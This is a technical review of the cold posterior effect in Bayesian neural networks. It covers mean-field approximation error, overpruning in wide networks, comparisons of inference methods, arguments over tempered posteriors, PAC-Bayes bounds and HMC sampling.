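Take a linear regression with two inputs and two weights, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \text{noise}$. The noise has variance 1, and so does the Gaussian prior on each weight. All ten observations have the input $x = (1, 1)$, so they carry information about the sum of the weights and none about the difference. The inverse of the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ is the prior's contribution plus one term per observation:

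$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 10\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}11 & 10\\ 10 & 11\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{21}\begin{pmatrix}11 & -10\\ -10 & 11\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without the noise, the variance of the prediction at an input $x$ is $x^\top\Sigma x$, which is $2/21$ at $(1, 1)$. It is this small because of the negative entries in $\Sigma$. If $w_1$ is higher than expected, $w_2$ is probably lower, and the two errors nearly cancel in the sum.

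The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance equal to the reciprocal of its diagonal entry in $\Sigma^{-1}$, or $1/11$. This is the variance the weight would have if the other were known. The true variance is much larger, $11/21$, so the approximation is overconfident about each weight, as its reputation suggests. But it also treats the errors in the two weights as independent, so they no longer cancel, and the variance at $(1, 1)$ is $1/11 + 1/11 = 2/11$, almost twice the exact value.

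The prediction at $(1, -1)$ depends on the difference between the weights. Its exact variance is 2, the same as before any data arrived, and its mean-field variance is again $2/11$.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean field, $T = 1$ | Mean field, $T = 11/21$ | Temperature that would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.095 | 0.52 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 0.182 | 0.095 | 11 |

In this model, cooling the posterior multiplies the mean-field variances by $T$ and leaves the means unchanged. A temperature of $11/21$ therefore reproduces the exact prediction at $(1, 1)$. The prior and likelihood are correct and there is no data augmentation, so the approximation alone produces this cold posterior effect. At $(1, -1)$ the same temperature makes the prediction worse, because the variance was already 11 times too small and cooling makes it 21 times too small.

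A tempered likelihood at $T = 1/2$ would also give the right variance at $(1, 1)$, by counting each observation twice. But it would move the average prediction there from $20/21$ to $40/41$ of the mean observed value. For this reason, Odgers and colleagues prefer the cold posterior when the aim is to match the exact posterior.

### Why the excess falls on familiar inputs

The same pattern holds for Bayesian linear regression in general, provided that the weights have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance $a$. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never less than the exact one. The proof is short. With $N$ observations, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and inputs collected in a matrix $X$, the inverse posterior covariance is $\Sigma^{-1} = I/a + X^\top X/\sigma^2$. For any covariance $C$ of the weights, the average predictive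 variance over the training inputs is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X\,C) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C) - \frac{1}{a}\,\mathrm{tr}(C)\right].$$

The first trace on the right equals the number of weights, both for the exact covariance $\Sigma$ and for the best mean-field covariance $S$. Subtracting one case from the other leaves

$$\text{mean-field average} - \text{exact average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{Na}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \mathrm{tr}(S)\right].$$

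The bracketed term is the amount by which the mean-field approximation understates the total variance of the weights, so it cannot be negative. The same error makes the approximation overconfident about the weights and underconfident about familiar inputs.

A second result explains why no single temperature corrects the variance in every direction. The ratios of mean-field variance to exact variance along the principal directions of the exact posterior always average to 1. In the example they are $21/11$ and $1/11$. So if the mean-field variance is too large in the directions where the training data vary most, it must be too small in others. Inputs unlike the training data tend to lie in the directions where it is too small, and a temperature tuned on familiar inputs shrinks it further.

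The mismatch grows with the number of weights. Suppose the ten observations share the same input, a vector of length 1 with $P$ equal features, and the noise and prior are the same as before. The exact variance at that input is 0.09 for any $P$, and the prior variance is 1.

| Weights $P$ | Mean-field variance at the training input | Temperature that matches there | Temperature that matches at right angles to it |
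|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.01 |

With 1,024 weights, the observations barely reduce the mean-field variance, and Odgers and colleagues prove that it approaches the prior's value as the number of weights grows. In their simulations of this size, the mean-field approximation at $T = 1$ had a much worse NLL than the MAP solution, which has no weight uncertainty. Setting the temperature too low did much less damage than setting it too high. If deep networks behave the same way, this would help explain why very low temperatures so often look harmless in benchmarks.

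They also tested the idea on several real regression datasets, using 500 fixed features computed from the inputs. To create unfamiliar test data, they sorted each dataset by one input and set aside a section. They looked for the temperature at which the mean-field predictions came closest to the exact ones. This temperature was below 1 on the training data and on familiar test data, by every measure of closeness they tried. It was always higher on the unfamiliar data, and often above 1.

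### From linear regression to deep classifiers

The theorem needs outputs that are linear in the weights and a Gaussian likelihood, which together give a posterior with a single peak. Deep classifiers have none of these properties, but they share an important feature with the bad case above, a loss that curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in most. As a small check beyond the linear case, Odgers and colleagues used IVON to fit two networks to a one-dimensional sine wave, one with layers of 16 units and the other with layers of 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well on average, but the larger network was considerably less certain in the region where it had data. Odgers and colleagues call this preliminary evidence and leave a full study of deep networks to others.

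In a classifier, too much variance would make the logits noisy, and averaging over noisy logits flattens the probabilities. With two classes, a difference of 3 between the logits gives the top class a probability of 0.95. If that difference has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, the averaged probability is about 0.80. This flattening hurts NLL and calibration but not accuracy, because symmetric noise leaves the averaged probability on the same side of one half. Mean-field classifiers at $T = 1$ often lose accuracy as well, so their average outputs must be wrong too. In linear regression with a fixed prior and noise level, by contrast, the mean-field average is exactly right.

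That changes when the same objective also sets the noise level. In *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) give a separate proof of the result about training inputs and work out its consequences. The ELBO's estimate of the noise variance is the average squared error plus the average predictive variance on the training inputs. In the two-weight example, the predictive variance would be $2/11$ instead of $2/21$. The model then attributes more of the data to noise, and at the next update the mean fits the observations less closely. Adding a limited set of correlations to the independent variances does not fix this underfitting. Keeping only the limited correlations makes the model overfit instead. A well-chosen temperature can correct the underfitting, and more data should reduce it.

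The prior can be misestimated in a similar way. In *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, Ober (2022) fitted the prior's standard deviation by maximizing the ELBO in a regression with 12 features. A full covariance recovered the true value of 0.155, but a mean-field approximation gave 0.092, a value that pulls the weights too strongly towards zero. Neither problem applies directly to networks such as IVON's, whose prior stays fixed during training and whose likelihood has no noise setting.

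### Wide networks and unused units

For neural networks with a fixed prior, the mean of a mean-field approximation can fail to fit the data because the KL term is too strong. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, studied fully connected networks as the number of units per layer, $M$, grows. Their theorem covers regression with odd activation functions ($\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$), such as tanh. As $M$ goes to infinity, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, whatever the data. The exact posterior's predictions instead converge to those of a Gaussian process that fits the data.

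With one hidden layer, the argument starts from the average output of a unit. If its incoming weights are centred on zero and its activation is odd, positive and negative outputs cancel. Moving the network's average prediction away from zero therefore means moving the centres of both the incoming and the outgoing weights, and the KL term charges for both. For $D$ inputs, this gives

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]\right\| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{M}}\left(1 + \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

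The KL term of the best approximation cannot keep growing with the width, because it can't exceed the resulting improvement in fit, which the data limit. The right-hand side therefore shrinks to zero as $M$ grows.

The guarantee does not show that practical image classifiers are in this regime. For one hidden layer, it requires $M$ to be large compared with the square of the number of observations, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The bounds are loose, though, and the problem can appear at much smaller $M$. In an experiment with two observations at $-1$ and $1$, networks with more than about 1,000 units had average predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior's average of zero.

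Most image networks also use the ReLU activation, which is not odd. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a wide ReLU network does learn, so the theorem cannot extend to every activation. But on all the datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks fitted the data less well. For two-class problems with odd activations, they prove that the mean and variance of the output return to the prior's, and they conjecture that the full distribution does too. They suggest that giving the KL term less weight, as successful variational methods have often done, may counteract this excessive pull toward the prior.

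Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, had already observed a related failure in much smaller networks. They fitted a mean-field approximation to a network with 50 tanh units on Boston house price data. In 39 of the units, the distribution of the outgoing weight narrowed around a value near zero and the distributions of all the incoming weights returned to the prior, so these units no longer affected the predictions.

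Switching off a unit reduces the KL term. The housing data have 13 inputs, so each unit has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. With a prior variance of 1, holding the 13 incoming weights to a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 23.5 to the KL term, even if their means are zero. Fixing the outgoing weight at zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 4.1, and the incoming weights can then return to the prior, where they add nothing. The ELBO is therefore higher without the unit unless the unit improves the fit by more than the difference.

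Poor optimisation does not seem to be why the approximation switches off units. Trippe and Turner generated data from networks with known weights and started the approximation at those weights with a small variance. It still switched off many units, though fewer when there were more data. The exact posterior would have remained very broad for most of the outgoing weights.

They also found that a more flexible approximation can predict worse. The most consistent of their variational methods added noise of a fixed, tuned width to every weight, so it could not switch units off this way. On the housing data, its average test log-likelihood was $-2.54$, where higher is better. Learning each variance separately gave $-2.62$, and allowing correlations within each layer gave $-2.89$. The last method lacked a noise-reduction technique that the others used, so its result may be partly due to harder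 training.

A large pretrained network can suffer an even more complete collapse. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, used one shared variance for all the weights, which is more restrictive than the usual mean-field Gaussian. For linear regression with $P$ weights and a prior variance of 1, they show that the best shared variance is

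$$\frac{P}{P + \kappa\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X)/\sigma^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of times the objective counts the data. In their model the trace stays roughly constant as features are added, so with $\kappa = 1$ the variance approaches the prior's. Setting $\kappa$ to the number of weights divided by the number of observations prevents this.

Odgers and colleagues then fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the objective to set the prior variances too. With $\kappa = 1$, the KL term fell towards zero during training, the fit to the labels hardly improved, and accuracy was 28.6 per cent. With the larger $\kappa$, accuracy was 87.3 per cent. Because the network has more than 20 million weights, the larger $\kappa$ amounts to counting each label over 20,000 times, which is equivalent to tempering the likelihood with $T$ below 0.00005. In their regression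 experiments, the larger $\kappa$ gave about the right variance near the data but too little far away.

### A comparison of seven inference methods

If the approximation is to blame, the size of the cold posterior effect should depend on which approximation is used. Cheng and colleagues tested this without data augmentation, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They tried seven inference methods, each with four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) and at temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, applying the temperature to the whole posterior. They ran every combination with three random seeds.

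Three of the methods fit a Gaussian: Bayes by Backprop, IVON and a Laplace approximation, which also treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights near the trained solution. The other four are particle methods, which train a group of networks together and push them apart. In Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD), each network $w_i$ takes steps of the form

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\left[\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)}\right], \qquad k(w_i, w_j) = e^{-\|w_i - w_j\|^2/h}.$$

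The first term in the bracket moves the network toward higher posterior density, and the second moves it away from nearby networks. The constant $h$ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) has a similar repulsion, but each network follows an average of the whole group's gradients, which can work badly when there are many weights. Both methods also have function-space versions that push the networks' predictions apart, because networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, and averaging identical predictions gains nothing.

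| Methods | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop and IVON | Strong improvement | Weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Laplace approximation | Varies with dataset and measure | Slightly better accuracy, good NLL, poor calibration |
| WGD and SVGD on weights | Little change | Strong, often equal to SGD or better |
| WGD and SVGD on predictions | Some improvement | Strong, often equal to SGD or better |

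The prior family made almost no difference. Within each method, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped at every temperature, even though the Cauchy distribution has far heavier tails than the Gaussian. The other measures showed a few gaps, such as for WGD on FashionMNIST, but these were much smaller than the gaps between methods. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first, then the temperature, and only then working on simple priors.

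This doesn't rule out the prior as a cause. All four families of priors treat the weights as independent, and their scales stayed fixed throughout. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* found that heavy-tailed priors mattered with SG-MCMC but, as here, not with mean-field inference. A crude approximation may hide differences between priors that a better one would reveal.

The stability of the particle methods across temperatures also has more than one possible explanation. Cooling multiplies the first term in the WGD step by $1/T$, so the repulsion matters less, and as $T$ approaches zero the method becomes an ordinary deep ensemble. If the repulsion between weights is already weak at $T = 1$, cooling changes little, and the method could predict well at every temperature without representing the spread of the posterior at any of them. This would fit with the function-space versions responding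 more to temperature, because their repulsion acts directly on the predictions. The comparison is good evidence that mean-field methods add a cold posterior effect of their own, but weak evidence that the exact posterior would do well at $T = 1$.

### The conflict with IVON's published results

IVON's poor result is surprising because Shen and colleagues had reported that it beat SGD on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 while counting each image once. They found the same with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where IVON reached 75.14 per cent accuracy with an NLL of 0.91, compared with 74.46 per cent and 1.08 for SGD.

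Tuning probably explains part of the conflict. For each combination of dataset, prior and temperature, Cheng and colleagues tried 12 settings for IVON and 18 for Bayes by Backprop, varying the learning rate, the schedule for halving it, and the batch size. They did not vary IVON's starting value $h_0$, which sets the initial width of its distribution and had a large effect on accuracy in Shen and colleagues' tests. A standard ResNet-18 also contains batch normalisation, which does not suit IVON. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their small search may have missed each method's best performance, and that choosing settings by validation accuracy may have led to worse scores on the measures of uncertainty.

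Their own results at low temperatures support the same conclusion. Near $T = 10^{-7}$, a mean-field distribution and the Laplace approximation are both so narrow that each amounts to a single network. If IVON still performs worse than the Laplace approximation there, excess variance cannot be the reason, and the training settings or the strength of the prior are more likely causes.

Poor tuning could have exaggerated the temperature effect. The usual way to cool IVON is to increase the data count in its formulas, which also narrows the starting distribution. At $T = 0.01$, the initial standard deviation is a tenth of its value at $T = 1$. A low temperature would then improve a run whose starting distribution was too wide, and a better $h_0$ might have fixed the same problem without cooling.

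IVON's good results don't refute the theory either. Coker and colleagues' theorem describes the best mean-field solution, and IVON seems to do well by stopping before it reaches that solution, because its distribution starts narrow and widens slowly. Trippe and Turner's finding that fixed-width noise beat learned variances fits this explanation. A fairer test would repeat the temperature sweep with $h_0$ tuned at each temperature and record how wide the final distributions are.

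However, mean-field error cannot explain the result that started the dispute, because Wenzel and colleagues used SG-MCMC, which does not treat the weights as independent. In Izmailov and colleagues' runs without augmentation, SG-MCMC needed no cooling on CIFAR-10, whereas the mean-field methods in Cheng and colleagues' comparison still did. Variational inference and sampling therefore seem to need low temperatures for at least partly different reasons. For sampling, the approximation could still be at fault if SG-MCMC misses important parts of the posterior. A comparison with full-dataset HMC can test this.

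## The view that tempering is legitimate

Some researchers consider temperature an ordinary modelling choice, like the strength of weight decay. They think good predictions below $T = 1$ need no special explanation and are not a sign of failure. The explanations so far instead treat a low temperature as a correction for a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the approximation.

### Temperature as a setting to learn

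The best-known defence is Wilson and Izmailov's *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. The guarantee for $T = 1$ assumes a correct model, but they argue that every model is misspecified. Neural networks are a particularly clear case because researchers usually take a standard architecture without asking whether its capacity suits the data. They would find it "highly surprising" if $T = 1$ were the best setting for any realistic model and dataset. They cite statisticians who recommend learning the temperature from data, for example by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and scores the predictions on it.

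Wenzel and colleagues objected that a low temperature counts the data more than once. Wilson and Izmailov answer that empirical Bayes does something similar. It chooses the prior's settings, such as its variance, to maximise the probability of the training labels, so it uses the labels once to choose the prior and again in the likelihood. MacKay recommended it for neural networks in the 1990s, and it is now widely accepted. Bayesians therefore already tolerate some reuse of data, but choosing one variance takes little information from 50,000 labels, whereas setting $T = 0.01$ counts each label a hundred times.

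Wilson and Izmailov also argue that cooling can help when the average contains few networks. The mean of ten draws from a standard Gaussian in ten million dimensions typically lies $\sqrt{10^7/10} = 1{,}000$ away from the true mean. At $T = 0.01$, the distance would be 100. But a Bayesian neural network averages predictions rather than weights. Wenzel and colleagues also estimated that even an infinitely large ensemble would improve their CIFAR-10 result at $T = 1$ only slightly.

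### Can a different likelihood produce the same posterior?

Wilson and Izmailov's most disputed claim is that a tempered posterior is simply the standard posterior of a model with a different likelihood, proportional to $p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}$. Wenzel and colleagues call this argument wrong. The new probabilities must sum to 1 over the classes, so the new likelihood has to be

$$p_T(y \mid x, w) = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}}{Z_T(x, w)}, \qquad Z_T(x, w) = \sum_k p(k \mid x, w)^{1/T}.$$

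The divisor $Z_T$ depends on the weights, so it affects which weights have high posterior probability. For example, with two classes and $T = 0.1$, $Z_T$ differs between a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.5.

| Quantity for one image | Network at 0.9 | Network at 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered likelihood | 0.349 | 0.00098 | 357 |
| New likelihood $p_T$ | 1.000 | 0.5 | 2 |
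| Divisor $Z_T$ | 0.349 | 0.00195 | 179 |

The tempered likelihood favours the confident network by 357 to 1, while the new likelihood favours it by only 2 to 1. Wenzel and colleagues are therefore right about classification, but Wilson and Izmailov are right about regression with a fixed noise level, where the divisor is the same for all weights and cancels.

The missing factor can go into the prior instead. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Yijie Zhang extends an earlier result for classification and writes the tempered posterior as

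$$\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, w)^{1/T}\,p(w) = \prod_{i=1}^n p_T(y_i \mid x_i, w) \times \left[p(w)\prod_{i=1}^n Z_T(x_i, w)\right].$$

The bracket acts as a prior that depends on the training images but not on their labels. When $T$ is below 1, it favours networks that make confident predictions on those images, whether or not the predictions are correct. Marek and colleagues built their confidence-rewarding priors on the same idea. Tempering the likelihood is therefore equivalent to changing both the likelihood and the prior, and in the example above most of the effect comes from the prior.

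Wenzel and colleagues found another repair, which keeps the original prior. They gave the leftover probability to an extra outcome, but rejected the idea as "entirely non-Bayesian" because they knew the outcome could never occur. (In Aitchison's curation model it does occur, when labellers disagree.)

Zhang's identity makes the tempered posterior a valid Bayesian posterior, but the usual predictions from it are not the altered model's Bayesian predictions. The altered model would also use $p_T$ for new images, so a class probability of 0.9 would become nearly 1. People who use cold posteriors average the original probabilities instead. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that the two models predict differently even where their posteriors coincide.

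### The exact case of Gaussian process regression

The case for treating temperature as an ordinary setting is clearest in regression with a Gaussian process. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, worked through this case. Let $K$ hold the prior covariances between the training points, $k$ the covariances between a new point and the training points, $k_*$ the prior variance at the new point, and $s^2$ the noise variance. The posterior for the function at the new point is Gaussian, with

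$$\text{mean} = k^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k_* - k^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k.$$

Multiplying $K$, $k$, $k_*$ and $s^2$ by $T$ leaves the mean unchanged, because the $T$ from $k$ cancels the $1/T$ from the inverse. It makes the variance $T$ times as large, because each term keeps one factor of $T$. Raising a Gaussian density to the power $1/T$ has the same effect. The cold posterior is therefore the exact posterior of a model whose prior variance and noise variance are both $T$ times the original. Tuning $T$ means tuning those two variances together, which Adlam and colleagues regard as a form of empirical Bayes.

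They tested this on 100 points from a known Gaussian process with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When the model used the correct value, $T = 1$ gave the best predictions. The best temperature was below 1 when the model's noise standard deviation was set to 1, and above 1 when it was set to 0.01.

The equivalence does not hold for classification because the softmax has no noise variance to rescale, and dividing its logits by $T$ gives $p_T$, not the tempered likelihood. Multiplying only the prior variance by a $T$ below 1 would shrink the logits and make predictions less confident.

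Adlam and colleagues defend cooling in classification because it better matches people's beliefs about clean labels. If one person labels a handwritten digit "7", we would expect a second person to agree. In a two-class example with a prior variance of 1,000, the model gave a 2 per cent probability that two labels for the same input would differ, which fell to about 0.4 per cent at $T = 0.01$.

They also found a cold posterior effect on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with two hidden layers. They sampled the function's values, so neither a mean-field approximation nor the many peaks of a weight posterior can explain the result. Inference was still not exact, because they had to sample 450,000 values, one per image and class.

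### Does the standard posterior underfit?

Zhang argues that misspecification produces a cold posterior effect only if it makes the posterior at $T = 1$ underfit. The argument concerns tempered likelihoods. Let $E(w) = -\log p(D \mid w)$ be a network's total loss on the training labels and let $\beta = 1/T$. The tempered posterior is proportional to $e^{-\beta E(w)}\,p(w)$, and differentiating its average loss gives

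$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[E(w)] = -\mathrm{Var}[E(w)] \le 0.$$

Lowering the temperature therefore never worsens the average fit to the training labels. If there is a cold posterior effect, lowering the temperature also improves predictions on new images. Some other distribution over weights then does better than the Bayesian posterior on both the training data and new data, which is how Zhang defines underfitting.

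The first half of the argument holds for any model, so the conclusion nearly restates the cold posterior effect. The argument does rule out the idea that $T = 1$ overfits and cooling acts as extra regularisation. The two losses are not quite comparable, because the training loss is averaged over individual networks while the test loss is computed on their averaged prediction. A varied group of networks can have a high average loss even if their combined prediction fits well.

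A second theorem gives a condition for the cold posterior effect. If updating the posterior at $T = 1$ on one more labelled image from the same source would, on average, improve its fit to the original training images, then slight cooling improves predictions on new images. If the fit would stay the same, a small change in temperature makes no difference to those predictions. The effect should therefore be small or absent when the data have already left little uncertainty in the posterior.

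Zhang's linear regression experiments, which used exact inference, are consistent with this. When the model assumed too much noise, the cold posterior effect was clear with five observations and much weaker with fifty. When it assumed too little noise, temperatures above 1 could give better predictions.

The next experiments used SG-MCMC to train convolutional networks on MNIST, with ten draws per posterior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.0005, the network fitted the training images badly and had a strong cold posterior effect. Raising the standard deviation to 1 greatly reduced the effect, as did using a larger network. Doubling the logits under the narrow prior also reduced it. Zhang presents this change as a better likelihood, but it is mathematically the same as doubling the standard deviation of the last layer's prior, so the result does not show whether the likelihood or the prior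 was the problem.

Ordinary augmentation strengthened the effect, while scrambling the pixels with a fixed permutation reversed it when measured by the average loss of individual networks. Zhang's conditions for augmentation predict both results.

The result for larger networks appears to conflict with that of Wenzel and colleagues, who found that larger fully connected networks needed lower temperatures. Zhang points out that Wenzel's group cooled the whole posterior. This also narrows the prior, so the training loss does not necessarily fall.

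### Why older advice favoured higher temperatures

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple example of why statisticians have usually raised the temperature for misspecified models. For each observation, they tossed a coin. On heads, they drew an input between −1 and 1 and an output that was pure noise around zero. On tails, they recorded the point $(0, 0)$. The best prediction is therefore always zero, and the model's only error is its assumption that the noise is the same everywhere.

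With 100 observations and polynomials of degree up to 50, the standard posterior overfitted badly. In the experiments, it put its weight on increasingly complicated models as data accumulated, even though the simplest one was best. The proposed remedy, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each candidate temperature. At each step it computes the posterior from the earlier observations and records how well individual draws from that posterior predict the next observation. It chooses the temperature with the lowest total prediction loss. In this example it raised the likelihood to a power of about 0.4, which corresponds to $T = 2.5$.

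This is consistent with the evidence from image classifiers. The exact points at $(0, 0)$ made the polynomial model give its data too much weight, whereas a standard image classifier seems to allow for more label noise than curated datasets contain. In Adlam and colleagues' regression experiment, changing only the assumed noise could move the best temperature above or below 1. SafeBayes also searches only temperatures of 1 and above, so it could not have selected a cold posterior.

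Success is also measured differently in the two literatures. Grünwald and van Ommen wanted good squared-error predictions and reliable error estimates. They write that "standard Bayes is just fine" for someone interested in log-loss, which is the NLL used for image classifiers. An average of several wrong models can have a better NLL than any one of them and still do badly on squared error. Their work supports changing the temperature when a model is wrong, but gives no direct reason to lower it to improve an image classifier's NLL.

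### Why temperature often stops mattering

In many ordinary statistical models, the choice of temperature hardly affects predictions once there are enough data. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved this for models whose posterior concentrates around a single best setting. Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from $n$ observations, using a flat prior. The predictive variance for the next observation is

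$$1 + \frac{T}{n}.$$

Cooling from $T = 1$ to $T = 0.1$ changes it from 1.01 to 1.001 with 100 observations, and from 1.2 to 1.02 with five. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (2023) gives a related result that, in models with few parameters, a fixed temperature does not affect the limiting distribution of the posterior mean.

McLatchie and colleagues note that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions of their analysis. The networks have far more weights than there are training images, so many different weight settings fit the labels, and the posterior does not concentrate on one of them. The large effect of temperature on CIFAR-10, even with 50,000 images, is a sign of this and is consistent with Zhang's finding that cooling matters less once the data have concentrated the posterior.

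The theorem also implies that, as data accumulate, the predictions at every fixed temperature converge to those of the same best-fitting model. If that model is miscalibrated, tempering at a fixed temperature will not correct it.

### Temperature in PAC-Bayes bounds

Generalised Bayes includes temperature in its definition. It chooses a distribution $q$ over weights by minimising the expected total loss plus $T$ times the KL divergence from the prior. The loss need not come from a likelihood, so its scale can be arbitrary. Doubling the loss with $T$ fixed would change $q$, so someone has to choose $T$ to set how much the loss counts relative to the prior. Standard Bayesian inference is the special case with $T = 1$ and the negative log-likelihood as the loss.

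PAC-Bayes theory (short for "probably approximately correct") arrives at a similar formula from guarantees about new data. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, use a bound that holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of training set:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{test loss}] \le \mathbb{E}_q[\text{training loss}] + \frac{T}{n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + \Psi(T)\right].$$

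The term $\Psi(T)$ reflects how far training and test losses can differ by chance. For a given $T$, the tempered posterior minimises the right-hand side, and this gives no reason to prefer $T = 1$ to other values.

The trade-off is easy to see for a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, where a standard inequality gives $\Psi(T) \le n/(8T^2)$. Writing $A$ for $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log(1/\delta)$, the bound on the gap between test and training loss becomes

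$$\frac{TA}{n} + \frac{1}{8T}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } T = \sqrt{\frac{n}{8A}}.$$

With 50,000 images and $A = 1{,}000$, the best temperature is 2.5 and the bound allows a gap of 10 percentage points. With $A = 12{,}500$, the best temperature falls to 0.71 and the allowed gap grows to 35 points. The best temperature therefore depends on how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and in this simple bound a temperature below 1 comes with a weak guarantee. These temperatures apply to the error rate and do not transfer to the NLL.

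Pitas and Arbel obtained a tighter bound for classification error by centring the prior on an already trained network. The bound closely followed the measured test error across temperatures on four image datasets. They acknowledge that PAC-Bayes bounds are more often loose than tight, so the theory is better at justifying the use of a temperature than at predicting which one to use.

Their other experiments show that a low temperature can improve accuracy but worsen calibration. They fitted Laplace approximations to ten trained networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and FashionMNIST, and averaged predictions over 100 draws. Accuracy was nearly always highest at the coldest temperatures, where the approximation shrinks to the single trained network. The best temperature for NLL was below, at or above 1, depending on the dataset. Some temperatures improved ECE, but except on FashionMNIST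 they generally reduced accuracy.

Choosing the temperature by accuracy can therefore lose much of the calibration that motivated the Bayesian method. This result comes from a Laplace approximation, which explores only the area around one solution, so it may not extend to SG-MCMC. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiments, cooling improved both accuracy and ECE.

### Whether a fitted temperature can represent belief

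The objection to tuning $T$ is that it turns a statement of belief into a predictor with an adjustable parameter. The posterior at $T = 1$ is what someone who accepts the prior and the likelihood should believe after seeing the labels. A temperature fitted to validation data is chosen because it gives the best score there, and that choice doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs.

Wilson and Izmailov reply that the standard posterior doesn't represent anyone's beliefs either, because nobody thinks the model is correct. They write that someone who knows the model is wrong and tempers accordingly ends up with "more of a true posterior".

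The first part of the reply is convincing. The second is weaker, because someone who believes a model is wrong still doesn't know whether to raise or lower the temperature, or by how much. The best temperature also depends partly on where training happened to end, which is unrelated to beliefs about photographs. Pitas and Arbel held the prior, the data and the temperature fixed, and found that Laplace approximations around ten similarly accurate networks could still have quite different test errors.

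The temperature also depends on the tuning method. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared five methods on a small linear regression, including a version that left out a relevant input. In that version, the temperatures from SafeBayes and from cross-validation on squared error settled near a constant as the data grew. Those from cross-validation on the log predictive density rose roughly in proportion to the number of observations, so extra data hardly sharpened the posterior. Some methods can also give a temperature of zero with a fixed probability, however large the sample. If the same data and model can lead to such different temperatures, the fitted temperature is hard to read as a belief about the model's errors.

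Tuning the temperature is still a reasonable way to build a predictor. But Bayes' rule no longer justifies the resulting probabilities, so they need checking against images that weren't used to choose the temperature.

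## Does the standard posterior fail when inference is nearly exact?

If exact sampling also gave poor predictions at $T = 1$, the problem would be the prior or the likelihood rather than the approximation. Izmailov and colleagues came closest to this test in 2021, when they ran HMC on the same two kinds of network that Wenzel and colleagues used. Without data augmentation, HMC at $T = 1$ was more accurate than ordinary training and than an average of 50 separately trained networks.

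### How HMC draws a sample

After giving the particle a random momentum $m$, HMC follows its motion for a fixed time $\tau$ by repeating

$$m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, m, \qquad m \leftarrow m - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w),$$

where $\Delta$ is the step size. It then accepts or rejects the end point.

If $\tau$ is too short, each sample closely resembles the last one. To choose it, take a single weight whose distribution is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$. The particle then swings back and forth like a pendulum:

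$$w(t) = w(0)\cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m(0)\sin(t/\alpha).$$

At $t = \pi\alpha/2$, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the new position is $\alpha\, m(0)$. This depends only on the random momentum, so it is a fresh draw. Izmailov and colleagues simulated for this long, with $\alpha$ set to the prior's standard deviation. They expected most weights to vary about as much under the posterior as under the prior, and confirmed this from their samples.

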